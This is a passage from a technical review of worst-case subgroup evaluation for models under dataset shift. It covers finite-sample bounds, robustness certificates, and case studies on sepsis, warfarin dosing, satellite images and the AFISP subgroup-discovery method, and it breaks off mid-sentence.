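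Subbaswamy and colleagues deal with discrete shifting variables by adding independent random noise, uniform between 0 and ε, to each fitted loss before they fit the threshold and select patients. The estimator's target then lies between $R_\alpha$ and $R_\alpha+\varepsilon$, because the noise raises each patient's loss by between 0 and ε. The resulting bias is at most ε and can only overstate the worst-case loss. In the sepsis study ε was 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy.

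This formally satisfies the condition, but such a small ε probably does little to make the interval more accurate. The noise spreads the tied patients over a range of width ε, and a threshold error has a second-order effect only if it is smaller than that range. A threshold that is off by 0.01 still produces an error of about 0.008 among the healthy. If threshold errors shrink at a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, the test set would need about $10^{15}$ patients to reduce them to 0.00001. A larger ε, perhaps 0.01, would make the normal approximation more believable and overstate the worst-case loss by at most 0.01. If $Z$ also takes only a few values, the evaluator can avoid most of the problem by averaging the losses within each kind of patient.

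A newer method from Whitehouse and colleagues handles ties by replacing the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average that favours the largest value more strongly as the sample grows. When the values tie, the softmax equals the maximum, so ties cause no bias. The method also restricts the root-mean-square error of the fitted functions instead of their largest error, though in the standard case the root-mean-square error must shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$. The same idea might work for worst-case subgroups, since $(\mu-\eta)_+$ is the maximum of $\mu-\eta$ and zero. However, Whitehouse and colleagues apply it to treatment policies, bounds on treatment effects and calibration error, and an extension to subgroups would have to account for the estimated threshold.

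*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a model is trained against the worst mixture of known groups. The method perturbs the estimated group weights many times, calculates an interval for each version and reports the union of the intervals. The union is wider than a single interval, but only one set of perturbed weights has to be close to the true weights.

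The most extreme tie occurs when a model does equally well on everyone. The worst-case loss then equals the mean loss, the lowest value it can have. Checking whether a confidence interval for the gap between the two includes zero may be a poor test of uniform performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) warns against this kind of test for some measures of how much performance varies, because it raises too many false alarms when the true value lies at the edge of its possible range. The paper instead tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has had an unacceptable drop in performance.

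### What goes wrong at small shares

Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance estimate scales with 1/α², so a small subgroup may require a large test set. The actual growth is usually slower. Each selected patient's deviation from the threshold counts 1/α times, which puts 1/α² into the variance, but only a fraction α of patients are selected. Without invariant variables,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)^2\mid\text{selected}\big]-(R_\alpha-\eta)^2.$$

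For a loss with a fixed range, the variance of the estimate grows no faster than 1/α, about as if the test set had only $\alpha n$ patients. A subgroup that size can include very few patients with the disease. About 2.1% of the patients in the sepsis study had sepsis, or roughly 210 of the 10,000 in the evaluation set. Because disease status was invariant, a subgroup with α = 0.1 contained only about 21 of them.

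Smoothing is a worse problem because the interval doesn't reflect it. Suppose the model has an error rate of 90% on 2% of patients and 10% on everyone else. The regression can't separate the 2% from a neighbouring 6%, so it fits a loss of 0.30 to all 8%. At α = 0.2 the estimate is still correct, at 0.18, because the subgroup includes the whole 8%. At α = 0.02 the true worst-case loss is 0.90, but the search picks a random quarter of the 8% and returns 0.30. With 10,000 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36, far below the true loss.

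Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that this underestimation can occur when the regressions use regularization, which penalizes complicated fits. Li and colleagues found signs of it in a classifier of satellite images, where the fitted losses had a much shorter upper tail than the observed ones. Part of that difference is expected because a conditional loss averages out random variation, but Li and colleagues think simple estimates of μ may consistently be too low in the tail.

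The smallest usable share therefore depends on the regression as well as on the number of patients.

### Guarantees for a finite test set

A central limit theorem describes what happens as the test set grows without limit. Li and colleagues also prove bounds that hold at any sample size, for the case without invariant variables and for losses between 0 and a maximum $B$. Let $K$ be the number of folds and $\bar\mu$ the best approximation to μ within the class of functions that the regression can fit. Theorem 2 states that, for each fold $k$, with probability at least 1−3δ,

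$$|\hat R_{\alpha,k}-R_\alpha|\le\frac{CB}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{r^*}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\|\bar\mu-\mu\|.$$

$C$ is an unspecified constant, and $r^*$ measures the complexity of the function class, meaning how easily functions near $\bar\mu$ can fit random noise. The last term is the error that remains if the class doesn't contain μ. A richer class reduces this term but increases $r^*$.

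For one common type of class, $r^*$ is roughly $v\log(n/v)/n$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With 10,000 patients, ten folds, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, the first part of the bound is about 0.74 $CB$ for $v$ = 10 and 2.8 $CB$ for $v$ = 1,000, and it would be far larger for a deep network.

Theorem 3 avoids $r^*$. With Δ for the mean squared error on the held-out fold, it gives

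$$|\hat R_{\alpha,k}-R_\alpha|\le\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{[\Delta(\hat\mu)-\Delta(\bar\mu)]_+}+\|\bar\mu-\mu\|+CB\left(\frac{2K\log(2/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}\right).$$

Li and colleagues call this bound dimension-free because neither the number of attributes nor the complexity of the function class appears in it. The number of attributes still matters, because if there are so many that the regression fits poorly, the first or second term is large. The advantage is that a deep network that predicts held-out losses well gives a tighter bound, whatever its size.

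The price is the fourth root in the last term. With the same numbers as before, that term is

$$\frac{2}{0.2}\,CB\left(\frac{20\times\log 40}{10{,}000}\right)^{1/4}\approx 2.9\,CB.$$

The worst-case loss can't exceed $B$, so the bound is uninformative unless $C$ is below about 0.34. Halving the term requires 16 times as many patients, and reducing it to 0.1 $CB$ requires about 7 billion patients. At δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds with only 85% probability, and only for one fold. To cover all ten folds with 95% probability, the evaluator could set δ to 0.05/30, which raises the term to about 3.5 $CB$.

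The first term is also hard to calculate, since nobody knows $\bar\mu$. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the held-out error of $\bar\mu$ with the lowest error that any function in the class achieves on that fold, which gives an upper bound on the term. But a very flexible network could fit the held-out losses perfectly, so the lowest error would be zero. The bound would then contain the whole squared error of $\hat\mu$, including the part due to chance. For a model with a 15% error rate whose mistakes are mostly unpredictable, the bound would be about 3.6 at α = 0.2, although no loss exceeds 1.

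Cross-entropy has no maximum unless the model's probabilities have a floor. With a floor of 0.001, $B$ is 6.9. Li and colleagues extend their results to some unbounded losses, but in that case they assume that the function class contains μ. These theorems show how the error depends on α, $n$ and the quality of the regression. To compute an interval, an evaluator will usually have to rely on the normal approximation.

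### The robustness certificate

An evaluator may find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a subgroup share. Li and colleagues define the robustness certificate as the smallest share at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable:

$$\alpha^*=\inf\{\alpha: R_\alpha\le\bar\ell\},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the highest tolerable loss. A smaller certificate is better, because it means that the model holds up even on small subgroups.

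In the example with four kinds of patient and disease status fixed, the worst-case loss for shares of at least 0.4 is

$$R_\alpha=0.08+\frac{0.068}{\alpha}.$$

If the hospital tolerates a loss of 0.25, then α* = 0.068/0.17 = 0.4. The loss stays within that limit when test ordering changes, as long as no kind of patient becomes more than 2.5 times as common among the healthy or among the sick. If disease status may shift too, the certificate rises to 0.49.

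The certificate differs from the share of patients whose own conditional loss exceeds 0.25, which is 16% here. *Nonparametric inference for sublevel-set probabilities of conditional average treatment effect functions* (2026) studies the analogous share for treatment effects and conjectures that the estimation error can shrink no faster than about $n^{-1/3}$. In its experiments, debiasing reduced the bias but increased the variance so much that the plug-in estimate usually had the lowest overall error. The certificate should be easier to estimate because it depends on an average over the subgroup, so patients near the cutoff matter less.

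Li and colleagues estimate α* from the plug-in curve, which never rises as α grows, so a bisection search can find the crossing point. The debiased curve can rise in places because its correction term changes with the selected patients. The plug-in certificate keeps the first-order bias that debiasing removes, but Li and colleagues bound its error. If disease may shift and the plug-in loss is within 0.01/α of the truth, the estimated certificate of 0.49 is off by at most about 10%, unless the true certificate is below a floor such as 0.3, in which case the model is more robust than reported.

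A hospital checking whether a model is safe enough is mainly concerned that the estimate may be too low, so it can use a one-sided 95% upper limit, $\hat R_\alpha+1.645\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, and find the smallest share at which this limit is acceptable. In the example with disease fixed and losses of 0 or 1, if the estimates equal the true values and the algorithm breaks ties at random, the certificate rises from 0.40 to about 0.43 with 10,000 patients and 0.49 with 1,000.

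Choosing the share α after seeing the whole curve is risky. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and an evaluator who looks for a share at which the model passes will tend to find one where the estimate is too low by chance. The evaluator would have to widen the two-sided intervals from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors to be free to report any of ten shares.

A simpler solution works for the certificate. The evaluator fixes the tolerable loss and a list of shares in advance, starts at α = 1 and moves down the list until the upper limit first exceeds the tolerance. The last share that passed is the certificate. It can be smaller than α* only if the upper limit was too low at the first listed share below α*, and the chance of that is about 5% however long the list is. This protects against lucky estimates, but not against someone deciding after seeing the result that the hospital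 only needed a share of 0.49.

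## What have applications to medical and image data shown?

A worst-case estimate from one hospital's data is useful only if it is informative about other hospitals. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this for a sepsis model, using records from two hospitals in the same network. One, Hospital A, supplied 278,947 emergency-department encounters from four years, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. They set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained the model on the rest.

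The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its 17 features were age, sex, and the lowest, highest and median values of heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, white blood cell count and lactate. The model also received an indicator for each missing laboratory value. The ordering rate for lactate tests was 11% at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, while the two hospitals ordered white blood cell counts about equally often.

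The researchers allowed test ordering to shift while holding disease status, age and sex fixed. They estimated the model's accuracy on the worst subgroup for subgroups making up different shares of the data, and recorded how many patients in each had the test. At a share of 0.39, 23% of the subgroup's patients had the test, the same percentage as at Hospital B. The researchers then ran the model on Hospital B's 96,574 encounters. Its accuracy was lower than at Hospital A, roughly equal to the worst-case estimate for a share of 0.39, and well within that estimate's 95% confidence interval.

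### How much the second hospital proves

This agreement is encouraging because the estimate used no data from Hospital B except its testing rate. But the theory doesn't require such a close match, since accuracy at Hospital B could have been well above the worst case. If the match isn't a coincidence, Hospital B's clinicians differ from Hospital A's in a way that harms accuracy almost as much as a shift of this size can. That is possible, but other differences between the hospitals might have caused some of the drop.

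One such difference is the sepsis rate. The paper's main text describes the two hospitals as similar in disease prevalence, but its appendix gives rates of 2.1% for Hospital A and 2.8% for Hospital B. The bound does not account for this difference because disease status is invariant. If the model missed half of all sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other patients, the extra cases alone would lower its accuracy by about 0.34 percentage points. The researchers could have removed this effect by reweighting Hospital B's patients to a sepsis rate of 2.1% before the comparison.

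A share of 0.39 may also be too large to cover Hospital B. It caps the weights at 2.56, which is above the 2.09-fold rise in the overall testing rate, but the bound covers Hospital B only if no combination of age, sex, disease status and test order became more than 2.56 times as common within its group. In the earlier hypothetical example, which had the same overall testing rates, the largest factor was 3, so Hospital B would fall outside the shift set. An evaluator would need testing rates for each group to check this, and could use those rates to estimate the loss directly by reweighting.

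A testing rate of 23% doesn't determine a single share, either. A subgroup with 48% of Hospital A's patients, including everyone who was tested, also has that rate. The researchers got 0.39 because the worst subgroup of that size left out roughly a fifth of the tested patients. The larger share would have given an accuracy bound at least as high, leaving Hospital B less room to meet it.

The two hospitals belong to one network, so they may well share protocols, record systems and laboratory methods. This makes it more likely that the model's error rate for each kind of patient is the same at both. A hospital outside the network would be a harder test. A single comparison also can't show how often the bound holds.

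### Accuracy and a rare disease

Subbaswamy and colleagues found that doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and concluded that the model is safe under a wide range of ordering patterns. But accuracy is a poor measure of safety for a disease that affects 2.1% of patients. The table shows three hypothetical models on 10,000 patients, 210 of whom have sepsis.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
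|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of cases | 126 | 98 | 98.18% |
| Catches 30% of cases | 63 | 98 | 97.55% |
| Never flags anyone | 0 | 0 | 97.90% |

A model that goes from catching 60% of cases to 30% loses only 0.63 percentage points of accuracy. It is then less accurate than a model that never flags anyone.

The worst-case search makes this problem worse when disease status is invariant. The model that never flags anyone has a loss of 1 on every patient with sepsis and 0 on everyone else. Its loss is constant within each group that $Z$ defines, so changes in test ordering can't affect it. Its accuracy would be 97.90% at every subgroup share, which would make a useless model look perfectly stable.

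The method works with any loss, so it isn't limited to accuracy. An evaluator could run the search on the sepsis patients alone and count only missed cases, which would give the lowest proportion of cases the model might catch. The sample would be small, because a subgroup with a share of 0.39 contains only about 82 sepsis patients. With almost 279,000 encounters available, the researchers could have held out 50,000, which would have included about 1,050 sepsis patients.

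Subbaswamy and colleagues also used the search to find out what kind of shift harms the model. They calculated the correlation between having sepsis and having a test in each worst subgroup, and it fell steadily as the subgroups got smaller. They inferred that the model will do worse at hospitals that test patients widely than at hospitals that test only those who look ill. This inference fits the mechanism that makes a test order informative, and it doesn't depend on getting the share exactly right. A hospital can also act on it, because it knows roughly how selectively its clinicians order tests.

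### Comparing models on their worst subgroups

Developers often have to choose which of several models will perform best under dataset shift. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their random forest with what they call the robust model, a second random forest trained to be insensitive to ordering policy. The robust model's advantage grew as the share became smaller, but it was statistically significant only at shares of 0.1 or less. Hospital B matched a share of 0.39, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the robust model for a hospital like B.

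They also compared the original model with qSOFA, a simple warning score based on respiratory rate, systolic blood pressure and alertness. A regulator might reasonably want a new model to do at least as well as a score that clinicians already use. On its own worst subgroups, the original model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every share.

That is a demanding comparison in one respect, since the search chose these patients to make the model look bad. But it doesn't guarantee that the model beats qSOFA under every ordering pattern within the limit. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of tested patients and 8% of untested ones, while the score is wrong on 30% and 6%. The model's worst subgroup consists of tested patients, and the model wins there by 20 percentage points. At a hospital that tests almost nobody, the score would win. To find such cases, the evaluator can replace the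 loss with the difference between the two losses,

$$\ell(Y,M(X))-\ell(Y,S(X)),$$

where $S(X)$ is the score's prediction, and search for the subgroup with the highest average difference. If the result is below zero, the model beats the score on every subgroup of that share. The same calculation would compare the two random forests on the same patients, instead of comparing each on its own worst subgroup.

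Because 98% of patients don't have sepsis, a score that raises alarms often loses a lot of accuracy even if it catches more cases.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations*, Li and colleagues compared four models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a common blood thinner. The right dose can vary tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause serious side effects. The data cover 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error, and include demographics, genetic markers, other medication, existing conditions and the reason for treatment.

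Earlier research had found that linear regression predicts the dose about as well on average as more complex models. Li and colleagues asked whether it still predicts poorly for some subgroups. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a version that penalizes large coefficients), random forests and boosted trees. They let every feature shift and treated none as invariant. To choose the smallest subgroup share to consider, they looked at patients aged 50 or over in each racial group. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, or about 240 patients.

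The four curves of worst-case loss nearly coincided down to subgroups of 5%, so the simplest model was no more vulnerable to shift than the others. But all four did much worse on small subgroups. At 5%, the loss was up to six times the average. The largest possible ratio was 20, since no weight exceeds 20 and the loss can't be negative. The models predict the square root of the dose and use squared error, so a sixfold loss means the typical error on that scale is about 2.4 times as large.

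Li and colleagues read the similar curves as support for linear regression. The curves don't show whether a better model is possible, however. With squared error, the conditional loss has two parts:

$$\mu(x)=\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X=x)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]-M(x)\big)^2.$$

The loss comes partly from variation in dose among patients with the same recorded features, which no model can remove, and partly from the model's own error. If the worst subgroup consists mainly of patients whose doses are inherently variable, four quite different models will all do badly on it. An evaluator could check whether the predictions in that subgroup are too high or too low on average. If they are, a better model might help. If the errors cancel out, more detailed records or closer monitoring of these patients may be the only remedy.

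The error bars in this study cover 50 repetitions with different random seeds, so they don't fully reflect the uncertainty from having only one sample of patients. The study also had no second population on which to check the estimates.

### Choosing a satellite-image model for later years

In another experiment, Li and colleagues did have later data to check against. The models assigned satellite images to 62 categories of building and land use, such as single-unit housing, and were trained on 76,863 images from 2013 or earlier. Li and colleagues calculated the worst-case loss on 11,483 other images from the same period, then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

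Three of the four models were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. DenseNet ERM minimizes the average loss, DenseNet IRM adds a penalty meant to favour relationships that hold across different settings, and DPN-68 has a different architecture. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the parameters of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, with those of a version fine-tuned on satellite images. Li and colleagues weighted the original at 60% and the fine-tuned version at 40% so that the averaged model would be about as accurate on past images as the other three.

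| Model | Past accuracy | Past loss | Later accuracy | Later loss | Later accuracy, Africa | Later loss, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

Someone choosing a model by its average loss on the earlier images would have picked DenseNet IRM. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lower worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the subgroup's share of the data got smaller. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss, both overall and in Africa, where all the models did worst.

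The contrast with average loss is partly artificial. CLIP WiSE-FT's loss on past images was originally 1.6, far below the other models' losses, so comparing average losses would also have favored it. Li and colleagues raised its loss to 2.78, matching the highest loss among the other models, to test whether the worst-case analysis could still identify the more robust model. They did this by changing the temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing which category it ranks first.

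The new temperature may also have helped CLIP WiSE-FT in the worst-case comparison. A model that gives all 62 categories the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every image, so its worst-case loss is 4.13 at every share. It would have a lower loss in Africa than any of the three ImageNet models, even though they classify almost a third of African images correctly. Their losses are so high because they give the true category a very low probability when they are wrong. The new temperature seems to have made CLIP WiSE-FT's probabilities flatter, since its accuracy on later African images is 23 percentage points below its past accuracy but its loss is only 0.30 higher.

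Accuracy is therefore more convincing evidence than loss, because the temperature doesn't affect it. CLIP WiSE-FT was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the others on all later images and 5 to 7 points more accurate in Africa. These gaps support choosing it based on the worst-case analysis, though they are smaller than the losses suggest. A search based on classification errors would have been a cleaner test, but Li and colleagues left that for future work because the conditional error rate is harder to fit.

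They repeated the comparison with two older ImageNet models, each paired with a CLIP mixture of about the same past accuracy and loss.

| Model | Past accuracy | Past loss | Worst-case loss at α = 0.1 | Later accuracy | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP mixture, 24% fine-tuned | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% | 3.36 |
| CLIP mixture, 27% fine-tuned | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% | 3.08 |
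| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% | 3.68 |

In both pairs, the model with the lower worst-case loss also did better later. All four later losses were below the corresponding worst-case losses, as expected if the change over time stayed within the shift set. But these comparisons don't add much independent evidence, because each one compares a version of CLIP with a model pretrained on ImageNet. Testing whether the worst-case loss can rank models trained on similar data would be more informative.

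The estimates depended heavily on which variables were allowed to shift. The worst-case loss was relatively mild when only region and year could shift, but it rose sharply when the true category could shift as well, because some categories are much harder to recognize than others. The mix of categories did change in the data, as the later African images included many more single-unit and multi-unit homes than the earlier ones. Li and colleagues also used CLIP's text encoder to describe the categories by the meaning of their names, but this hardly changed the results.

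DenseNet and DPN date from 2017 and CLIP from 2021, so the ranking doesn't help in choosing an image model in 2026. But the procedure works with any type of model, because it requires only the loss on each case and a set of attributes. Li and colleagues suggest that the attributes for a language model might include prompt length.

### Turning the worst subgroup into a readable description

A worst-case search returns a list of cases, which a hospital can't easily use as a warning. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) presents AFISP, a method that converts such a list into short descriptions, such as "sepsis and anaemia".

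Hospitals differ in many ways besides test ordering, and the AFISP paper gives this as its motivation. It cites research showing that a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. The 2021 study held disease status fixed, but AFISP lets all the chosen characteristics shift.

The researchers applied AFISP to a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate, defined as dying in hospital, needing an unexpected transfer or having a long stay in intensive care. They modeled it on the Advanced Alert Monitor, a system used at 19 hospitals, so its weaknesses may not be shared by the original. They trained it on data from one of five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network and evaluated it on 60,998 encounters from all five.

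1. The researchers chose 91 characteristics that could define a subgroup. These included more than 80 medical conditions, along with age, sex, hospital size and the circumstances of admission.
2. They estimated each patient's expected loss from these characteristics and found the worst subgroup at a range of shares.
3. In each worst subgroup, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a patient who deteriorated had a higher score than one who didn't. It was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%.
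4. They set a minimum of 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler baseline model, and found that the worst 10% of patients fell below it.
5. A rule-learning algorithm called SIRUS then looked for combinations of up to three characteristics that distinguish this 10% from everyone else. SIRUS builds many decision trees and keeps the rules that recur in enough of them.
6. The researchers kept a rule only if the AUROC among the patients it describes was significantly below 0.944, after correction for multiple tests, and if those patients' expected loss was also clearly higher.

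Thirteen subgroups remained, including these:

| Subgroup | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

Nine of the 13 descriptions combine two characteristics. An audit of one characteristic at a time would have found that the model does worse on patients with sepsis, but not how much worse it does when they also have respiratory failure. (Even readable descriptions can be unclear. The published table lists "nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia" twice, once for 310 patients and once for 1,468, so at least one of these labels must be wrong or incomplete.)

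The AUROC figures are not worst-case bounds. The search finds the patients with the highest expected loss, and these may not be the subgroup with the lowest AUROC, because AUROC compares pairs of patients rather than averaging individual losses. A low AUROC within a subgroup may also reflect how similar its patients are. Across a whole hospital, many pairs consist of a very sick patient and someone with a minor problem, and these are easy to rank. Among patients who all have sepsis and respiratory failure, fewer pairs are easy, so the AUROC may fall even if each patient's predicted risk is correct.

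### Why a rule doesn't reproduce the subgroup

The fitted loss that determines who is in the worst subgroup depends on 91 characteristics. A patient might be in it because advanced age, heart failure, a winter admission and a small hospital each raise the expected loss a little. A rule with at most three conditions cannot include all four of these factors. Conversely, a patient with anaemia and lung disease may have a low expected loss because the rest of the case is straightforward.

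Subbaswamy and colleagues measured how well SIRUS recovered membership of the worst 10%. With a cutoff that captured 80% of the members, it correctly left out 86.3% of the other patients. Only 39% of the patients it selected belonged to the worst subgroup, though the researchers describe the recovery as accurate. The share is low because the subgroup is small. SIRUS found 4,880 of its roughly 6,100 members, but also selected 13.7% of the other 54,900 patients, or about 7,520 people.

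This doesn't invalidate the 13 descriptions, because the researchers calculated the AUROC directly for the patients who fit each one. But the worst-case guarantee applies only to the original subgroup, not to the descriptions. If a hospital stopped using the model for all 13 groups, the remaining patients might still include a badly served group, and the hospital would have to run the search again to find out.

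The significance tests may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers found and tested the rules on the same evaluation data. The correction for multiple tests accounts for the rules they tested but not for the search that produced them. This optimism can hardly explain an AUROC of 0.81, whose confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.84, but it is a more serious concern for the subgroups at 0.93, just below the cutoff of 0.944. Testing the rules on a new set of patients would resolve this concern.

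SliceFinder, an existing program, instead checks every combination of up to two characteristics. On the same data, it examined 34,716 combinations and reported 748 poorly served groups, including all 13 from AFISP. Many of the 748 overlap heavily, so a reviewer would have to read many near-duplicates. AFISP's shorter list is easier to use, but it can omit poorly served groups. In simulated data, the researchers gave a quarter of the cases random labels, and AFISP identified this group in 83.4% of trials, compared with 94.6% for SliceFinder. The difference wasn't statistically significant over 50 trials, but AFISP still missed this large and badly affected group in about one trial out of six, which is a considerable failure rate.

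AFISP's advantage is speed. The number of pairs of characteristics grows with the square of the number of characteristics, and the number of triples with the cube. In tests with up to 5,000 characteristics, SliceFinder's running time grew much faster than AFISP's. AFISP's worst-case curve can also reveal a weakness that no short rule describes, if the underlying regression is good enough to detect that weakness.

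The researchers then tried to improve the model for patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease by adding more of them to the training data and keeping the rest of the data fixed. With 2,000 added patients, the group's AUROC became comparable to that of many of the other 12 groups, and the model also improved on the whole evaluation set. The original model was trained on data from only one hospital, and the added patients came from the other four, so some of the improvement may come from including those hospitals rather than from including more patients with both conditions.

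### Recent studies and the American regulator

Clinical research from 2026 still uses fixed lists of groups, as well as automatic searches. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examined 158 groups specified in advance, including pairs of characteristics only if at least 50 patients in the training data had both. It measured the difference in performance between a random forest and a logistic regression within each group, not how badly either model could perform. In nine groups, the difference was distinguishable from a minimum chosen beforehand. None of the 158 groups met the study's criteria for high priority, with or without a correction for multiple tests. As with any fixed list, groups not on it could still have problems.

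In medical imaging, the feature that causes errors may not be in the patient's record. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searches automatically for groups that share such a feature. In a controlled test with two kinds of image artefact, the search found separate groups for every combination of the two. Looking at one artefact at a time missed the true performance gap. A worst-case search limited to recorded attributes would also miss such a gap if those attributes were unrelated to the artefacts. The evaluator would first have to extract suitable attributes from the images.

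The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, funded the 2021 sepsis study with an award of $97,144, and some of its staff co-wrote the AFISP paper. By the time the AFISP paper appeared, the FDA had authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. Neither paper reports that the agency requires worst-case subgroup evaluation or has based a decision on it, and the sepsis paper states that its contents don't necessarily represent the FDA's official views.

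Both papers describe how a reviewer might use the results. In the sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that a warning label could include the ordering patterns under which the model performs poorly. The AFISP paper proposes repeating the search after a device is in use, when new groups may have appeared or small ones may have grown large enough to detect. It also suggests taking the minimum acceptable performance from an already approved device, which would let a reviewer fix the standard before seeing the new model's results.

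## How large a shift should be considered, and can the bound fail?

A worst-case loss of 0.216 at a share of 0.5 means little to a hospital until someone works out what kind of hospital it describes. If the shifting variable is a yes-or-no test order, this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose clinicians test a fraction $p$ of some group of patients. No weight can exceed 1/α, so the tested fraction can grow to at most $p/\alpha$ and the untested fraction to at most $(1-p)/\alpha$. The new testing rate $q$ therefore lies in the range

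$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right)\ \le\ q\ \le\ \min\left(1,\;\frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

In the example with four kinds of patient, clinicians test 10% of the healthy and 60% of the sick, and disease status stays fixed.

| Share α | Reachable rate, healthy | Reachable rate, sick | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0–12.5% | 50–75% | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 0–20% | 20–100% | 0.216 |
| 0.4 | 0–25% | 0–100% | 0.250 |
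| 0.2 | 0–50% | 0–100% | 0.320 |
| 0.1 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0.460 |

The worst case combines the highest testing rate for healthy patients with the lowest for sick patients. At α = 0.4, which may sound moderate, no sick patient gets the test. At α = 0.1, every healthy patient gets it and no sick patient does, so a smaller α can't raise the loss.

The evaluator can also start from an expected change and calculate the share needed to cover it. For a change from $p$ to $q$, the share must be no larger than the smaller of $p/q$ and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ in every group. Suppose the hospital thinks that testing of the healthy could rise to 15% and testing of the sick could fall to 50%. The first change requires a share of 0.67 and the second a share of 0.80, so the evaluator must use 0.67. At that share, however, the search can lower the testing rate for the sick to 40%, which the hospital had ruled out.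 The resulting bound is 0.182, while the highest loss within the hospital's own limits is 0.172. The gap is small here, but it widens when one group's testing rate could change much more than the other's.

### A subgroup of 20% in which no sick patient has a test

Thams and colleagues object to worst-case subgroups mainly because it is hard to choose a plausible share of the population for the subgroup. In their simulation, half the patients have a disease, and clinicians test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A model that predicts disease from whether a test was ordered and what it showed is 75% accurate. At any share below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, where the model's accuracy is 16%. That includes a share of 20%, which may seem a reasonable choice.

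Larger shares have a milder form of the same problem. At α = 0.5, the formula above allows healthy patients to be tested more often than sick ones, at rates of 54% and 46%.

The bound is still valid in both cases, and Thams and colleagues don't reject subgroups altogether. They call the two approaches complementary.

### Changing the log-odds of a test

They instead describe the shift with a few numbers that have a direct meaning. A test with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A shift adds δ to the log-odds. With δ = 1, the odds are multiplied by 2.72, so a testing rate of 10% becomes 23% and a rate of 60% becomes 80%. Using the same δ for every patient represents clinicians testing all patients more often or less often. Using a separate δ for sick patients also allows clinicians to become more or less selective about whom they test.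 The shift set is all the values of δ that the evaluator allows.

Thams and colleagues show how an evaluator might narrow the set in three rounds, using the same simulated model.

1. With no limits on either number, the worst case is again the hospital that tests exactly the wrong patients, and accuracy is 16%.
2. They then limit the additional change for the sick to between −1 and 1. The worst case is now a hospital that tests nobody. The model calls every untested patient healthy, so it is right about half of them.
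3. Finally, they require the same δ for everyone and let the overall testing rate fall by at most 20 percentage points, from 50% to 30%. The worst-case accuracy is 69%.

A subgroup search can cover the third shift too. The untested fraction of the sick rises from 27% to 51%, so the share must be about 0.52. At that share the search can also raise testing among the healthy to 51%, because a single cap on the weights can't require testing to fall for everyone together. The worst-case accuracy is then about 55%.

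Thams and colleagues suggest repeated rounds of showing domain experts the worst-case shift together with the model's loss, then tightening the limits on the shift if it looks unrealistic. Seeing the loss could bias the experts, who have a reason to call a shift unrealistic when the loss is high and are unlikely to question it when the loss is low. It would be safer to ask them which testing rates are realistic before showing them any accuracy figures.

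### A quadratic approximation to the loss

For any given δ, the evaluator can estimate the loss by reweighting, as in the earlier examples. Finding the worst δ is harder. The reweighted loss can have several peaks, so a search may stop at the wrong one, and where the weights are large, a few patients dominate the estimate. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near δ = 0 with a second-order Taylor expansion,

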